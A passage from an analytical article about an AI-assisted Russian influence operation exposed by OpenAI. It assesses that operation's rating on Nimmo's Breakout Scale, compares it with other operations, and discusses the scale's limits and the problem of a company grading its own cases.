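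The best evidence may be the Social Research Center's payroll. Its employees received salaries, so they or their banks should have records of who sent the money. A payment from Intertechtrade or JSC Inter would connect the centre with Politology and, if the journalists are right about those companies, with the SVR. A payment from an unknown company would at least give investigators a name to look up.

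OpenAI could help by publishing the dates of the operators' claims about Argentina and the wording of some of their questions about Politology. It could also say whether the operators' memos contain any of the project names in the leak, such as "Magadan", Politology's name for an anti-Western media campaign. An outsider probably wouldn't have known that name before February 2026.

Forbidden Stories could look for a link in Politology's internal documents. Its reporters have consulted some from December 2025, in addition to the original leak. If Politology was funding the centre, and the centre was already paying researchers by then, those documents might mention the centre, Mia Clark or a matching salary. Finding no such mention would prove less than finding one, because a network that hid its own funding behind two companies might also have kept a front organisation out of its ordinary accounts.

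## How far the operation reached

One of the operators' stories spread from a school in Lima to a Polish member of the European Parliament, so OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale. The rating describes where a story went and who picked it up, but not how many people read or believed it.

### The six categories

Investigators who expose an influence operation rarely know what its organisers wanted, so they can't easily say whether it worked. Nimmo addressed this problem in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He proposed that investigators look at where the material travelled, which they can observe from the moment somebody posts it and which other people can check.

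The lower half of the scale depends on whether the material stays on one platform, such as X or TikTok, and whether it stays within one community of users. The upper half depends on who picks it up outside social media.

1. The material spreads in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either in one community on several platforms or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads in several communities on several platforms.
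4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Prominent people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or another concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

An operation can skip categories. The first Peruvian article about the school event had only two known social media posts behind it, both on X, and the story went from there into newspapers.

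### Why OpenAI chose Category 5

According to NPR, OpenAI considered the school story the widest-reaching it had found because a political figure responded to it in public. This fits Nimmo's definition fairly well, since someone as prominent as a member of the European Parliament is likely to draw more attention to an event by calling for an entry ban after reading about it.

The fit is imperfect because Nimmo wrote of people who amplify an operation, and a reaction isn't always amplification. Bot Mutiny mentions only that some of the press articles included the politician's reaction. He may have posted the story to his own followers, which would have brought it to a new audience. He may instead have just answered a reporter's request for comment, in which case the audience was mostly the reporter's and a strict grader might have rated the operation no higher than Category 4.

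Johnson instead links the high scores to fact-checks and official denials, which he says tend to appear once a story is too big for the authorities to ignore. But Nimmo's definition of Category 5 does not include denials, and officials may deny a rumour while it is still small, for example during street protests, because they fear what it could become.

A denial can also spread the rumour. Bolivia's government posted its denial of the water recording on Facebook, where some people may have learned of the rumour for the first time. A denial is therefore better evidence that officials noticed a story than that the public did. The government still had reason to respond, since people who expect their taps to run dry need an answer.

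The Category 5 rating also applies to only one story. The recruitment video in Ecuador is known to have appeared on TikTok and in a fact-check. On that evidence, the video alone would fall in Category 1 or 2, unless a fact-check counts as media amplification, which seems unreasonable.

### The case for Category 6

Three events could support a higher rating.

The politician's suggestion of a ban is the weakest of them, because a member of the European Parliament does not decide who may enter Poland. Category 6 would have applied if the Polish government had adopted the idea because of the story.

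The schools are a better argument. At least one held an event, very probably because of a forged order, and that is certainly what Nimmo calls "some other form of concrete action". But the event came before the story, and the operators needed it as material for the story. The scale is meant to show what happens as material spreads. If obeying a forged email were enough to raise an operation's rank, one that fooled a single principal and never reached a newspaper would rank above one that got widespread front-page coverage.

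The third candidate is the warning that Lima's education authorities sent to schools. A public body acted because of the operation, and Nimmo's summary doesn't require the action to be one the operators wanted, so read literally, it may put the operation in Category 6. But the authorities were responding to a forged document, as they might have if a prankster had sent it, and they changed no policy on Ukraine or anything else the operators cared about.

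Category 5 is the most sensible reading, but a different grader could defend a 4 or a 6 from the same facts.

### OpenAI's other ratings

High ratings are rare. None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), its first report on the subject, scored above 2. Johnson writes that few have done so since. The other cases that OpenAI rated in 2026 help to show what separates one category from the next:

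| Operation | Apparent origin | Category | Where the material went | Audience information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Russia | 5 | Peruvian and Polish press, then a politician | No figures in the press accounts |
| Bogus Bylines (articles) | Iran | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | 3 (lower end) | Five platforms, with some signs of real readers | Telegram channels with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
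| Bogus Bylines (comments) | Iran | 2 | Social media comments in English and Persian | Relatively few likes, views or replies |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Probably China | 1 | X only | Little or no engagement with most posts |

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which operators used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw cartoons of President Trump. Accounts that appeared to be fake posted this material on X, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread further.

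The International Burke Institute was active on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Category 3 also requires posts to spread beyond one community, and OpenAI saw some indications that the institute's posts had reached authentic audiences. Most posts got few views, though the institute did better on Telegram. One of its operators made logos for a dozen channels there, aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. Some of those channels promoted the institute and its "sovereignty index", which was flattering to Russia.

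The volume of material has little effect on the rating. Antoniuk reports that the Bogus Bylines articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. There were far more of them than known articles about the school in Lima, but they got the lower rating because no prominent person is known to have amplified them.

Even the 4 may be slightly too high. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, but anyone can sign up and post there without an editor's review, which makes it closer to social media than to a newspaper. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, is a stronger example. NPR, citing NBC News, reports that the site published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors and has since removed their author pages.

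### Real outlets and fake accounts

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI found that among the 30 operations it has exposed, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

This is partly true by definition, because the Breakout Scale puts any operation that gets into the mainstream press straight into Category 4, while one that stays on social media can't rise above 3 unless a prominent person picks it up or it leads to some action. The lesson also compares successes with attempts, because it covers only operations that "land" their content. It would exclude an operation that used the same method but whose pitches all ended up in editors' spam folders.

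The Iranian case is a fairer comparison because the same group tried both methods over the same period. Its comments attracted little attention, while its articles ran in outlets with established readerships. But Johnson reports that the articles also often drew few comments or reactions on social media. An article in an outlet with nearly 2 million followers has a chance of being read, but most followers of a Facebook page never see most of what it posts.

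The lesson is still plausible, because a newspaper already has readers and some of their trust, which a new account lacks. In remarks that Michigan Public carried in 2024, Nimmo had already called distribution the main challenge for such operations.

### What the rating leaves out

The scale lets analysts judge an operation "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted", according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020). Investigators can therefore use it within days of finding an operation, but a Category 5 rating can't show that anyone changed a vote or an opinion.

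A higher category also doesn't necessarily mean a bigger audience. If 300 people read an article and one of them, a politician, repeats its claim at a press conference, the story is in Category 5. A video that 3 million members of one community watch on TikTok and nobody mentions elsewhere stays in Category 1. The steps between categories aren't equal either, so it makes no sense to say that Dark Clark was five times as successful as "Tech and Tariffs".

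Antoniuk, Bot Mutiny, Johnson, Lautman and NPR give no count of views, shares or readers for any of Dark Clark's material, including the press articles, the forged recordings and the research centre's publications, which is a serious gap. The closest evidence of reach is OpenAI's finding, which Antoniuk reports, that some of the claims spread far enough for fact-checkers and officials to respond.

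Some audience figures probably exist. TikTok displays a view count on public videos, so an archived copy of the recruitment video's page might show it. The newspapers should know how many people opened their articles. Outsiders have made such counts before, as the Stanford researchers did for the letter forged in a Polish general's name.

Even good audience figures would not show what people believed. In *On Disinformation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Wanless (2020) wrote that the impact of influence operations was difficult to evaluate precisely. Here, a researcher would need to know what Polish readers thought of Ukraine before the school story and what they would have thought without it.

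The 2026 paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* also criticizes the scale, arguing that it suits campaigns meant to go viral but works badly for those that don't need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic, which in April 2025 described a service that ran fake social media personas for paying clients. Anthropic wanted additional measures for operations built on "relationship building and community integration".

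The Social Research Center is an example of the problem. It gave its controllers a staff and access to experts, and a single well-placed contact could have been more useful to them than thousands of readers. OpenAI rated Dark Clark a 5 because of the school story, to which the centre may have contributed nothing. If OpenAI had found only the centre, it might have given the operation a much lower rating, however elaborate the front was. OpenAI acknowledged the same mismatch in the Burke case, where it thought the infrastructure was more significant than the audience.

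### A company grading its own cases

OpenAI found Dark Clark in its own records, decided to publish the case and then graded it. Its investigators can only find operations that use its products, and they may miss some of those. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the operators' use of AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught. More careful operators would be missing from OpenAI's 30 cases, so the cases cannot show how far those operators' stories travelled.

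"First at that level" therefore refers only to OpenAI's cases. An earlier operation also met the standard for Category 5. In 2016, people close to Donald Trump's campaign retweeted an account that claimed to speak for Tennessee Republicans but belonged to Russia's Internet Research Agency.

Another concern is that Nimmo devised the scale and now works on OpenAI's investigations. He published it years before joining the company, so he can hardly have designed it to suit OpenAI. Brookings disclosed at the time that Facebook had given him access to data for his wider research, and that Facebook, Google and Twitter helped fund the institution. The more practical worry is that using the scale requires judgement, as the choice between 4, 5 and 6 shows, and its author may be slow to see where it fits badly. An outside researcher could test how much the scores depend on the grader by grading the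 same cases without knowing OpenAI's scores.

OpenAI has commercial reasons both to overstate and to understate a campaign's reach. A high rating makes its investigators look important, but it also advertises that a Russian operation used ChatGPT. "Tech and Tariffs" is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't routinely exaggerate. Accounts that appeared to belong to the same network had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI complained about this at length but gave the campaign the lowest possible rating.

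Much of the evidence for the rating is public, which is the best reply to these objections. Anyone can read the Peruvian and Polish articles, the education authorities' warning and the Bolivian denial. Reporters have already checked similar evidence in the Iranian case. OpenAI did not name the outlets, according to Antoniuk, but NBC News counted articles at one of them.

However, only OpenAI's account records link the operators to the stories. If the operators had only claimed credit for someone else's school event, the story would have spread just as far, but the 5 would belong to another operation.

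Data from a second company can sometimes help show how far an operation reached. After OpenAI shared information about the Burke Institute, Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta also reported that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic websites. The accounts of Dark Clark mention no similar finding by a second company.

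Brandt, who used to direct the American government's centre on foreign malign influence, wants AI companies to publish such findings regularly, as social media companies learned to do over the past decade. She argues that AI companies can see activity that governments and social media platforms may miss. Regular reports would create a public record, give journalists and academics leads, and let other companies act against the same people. She was responding to the Burke case, in which the institute listed at least three current and former experts from her organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations, without their knowledge.

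Regular reporting would reduce the selection problem if AI companies also published operations that failed and gave dates, links and view counts for each item. Outsiders could then grade the cases themselves, but they would still depend on company data. Wanless noted in 2020 that most of what was known about influence operations came from social media companies, and AI companies would now be a second source of the same kind.
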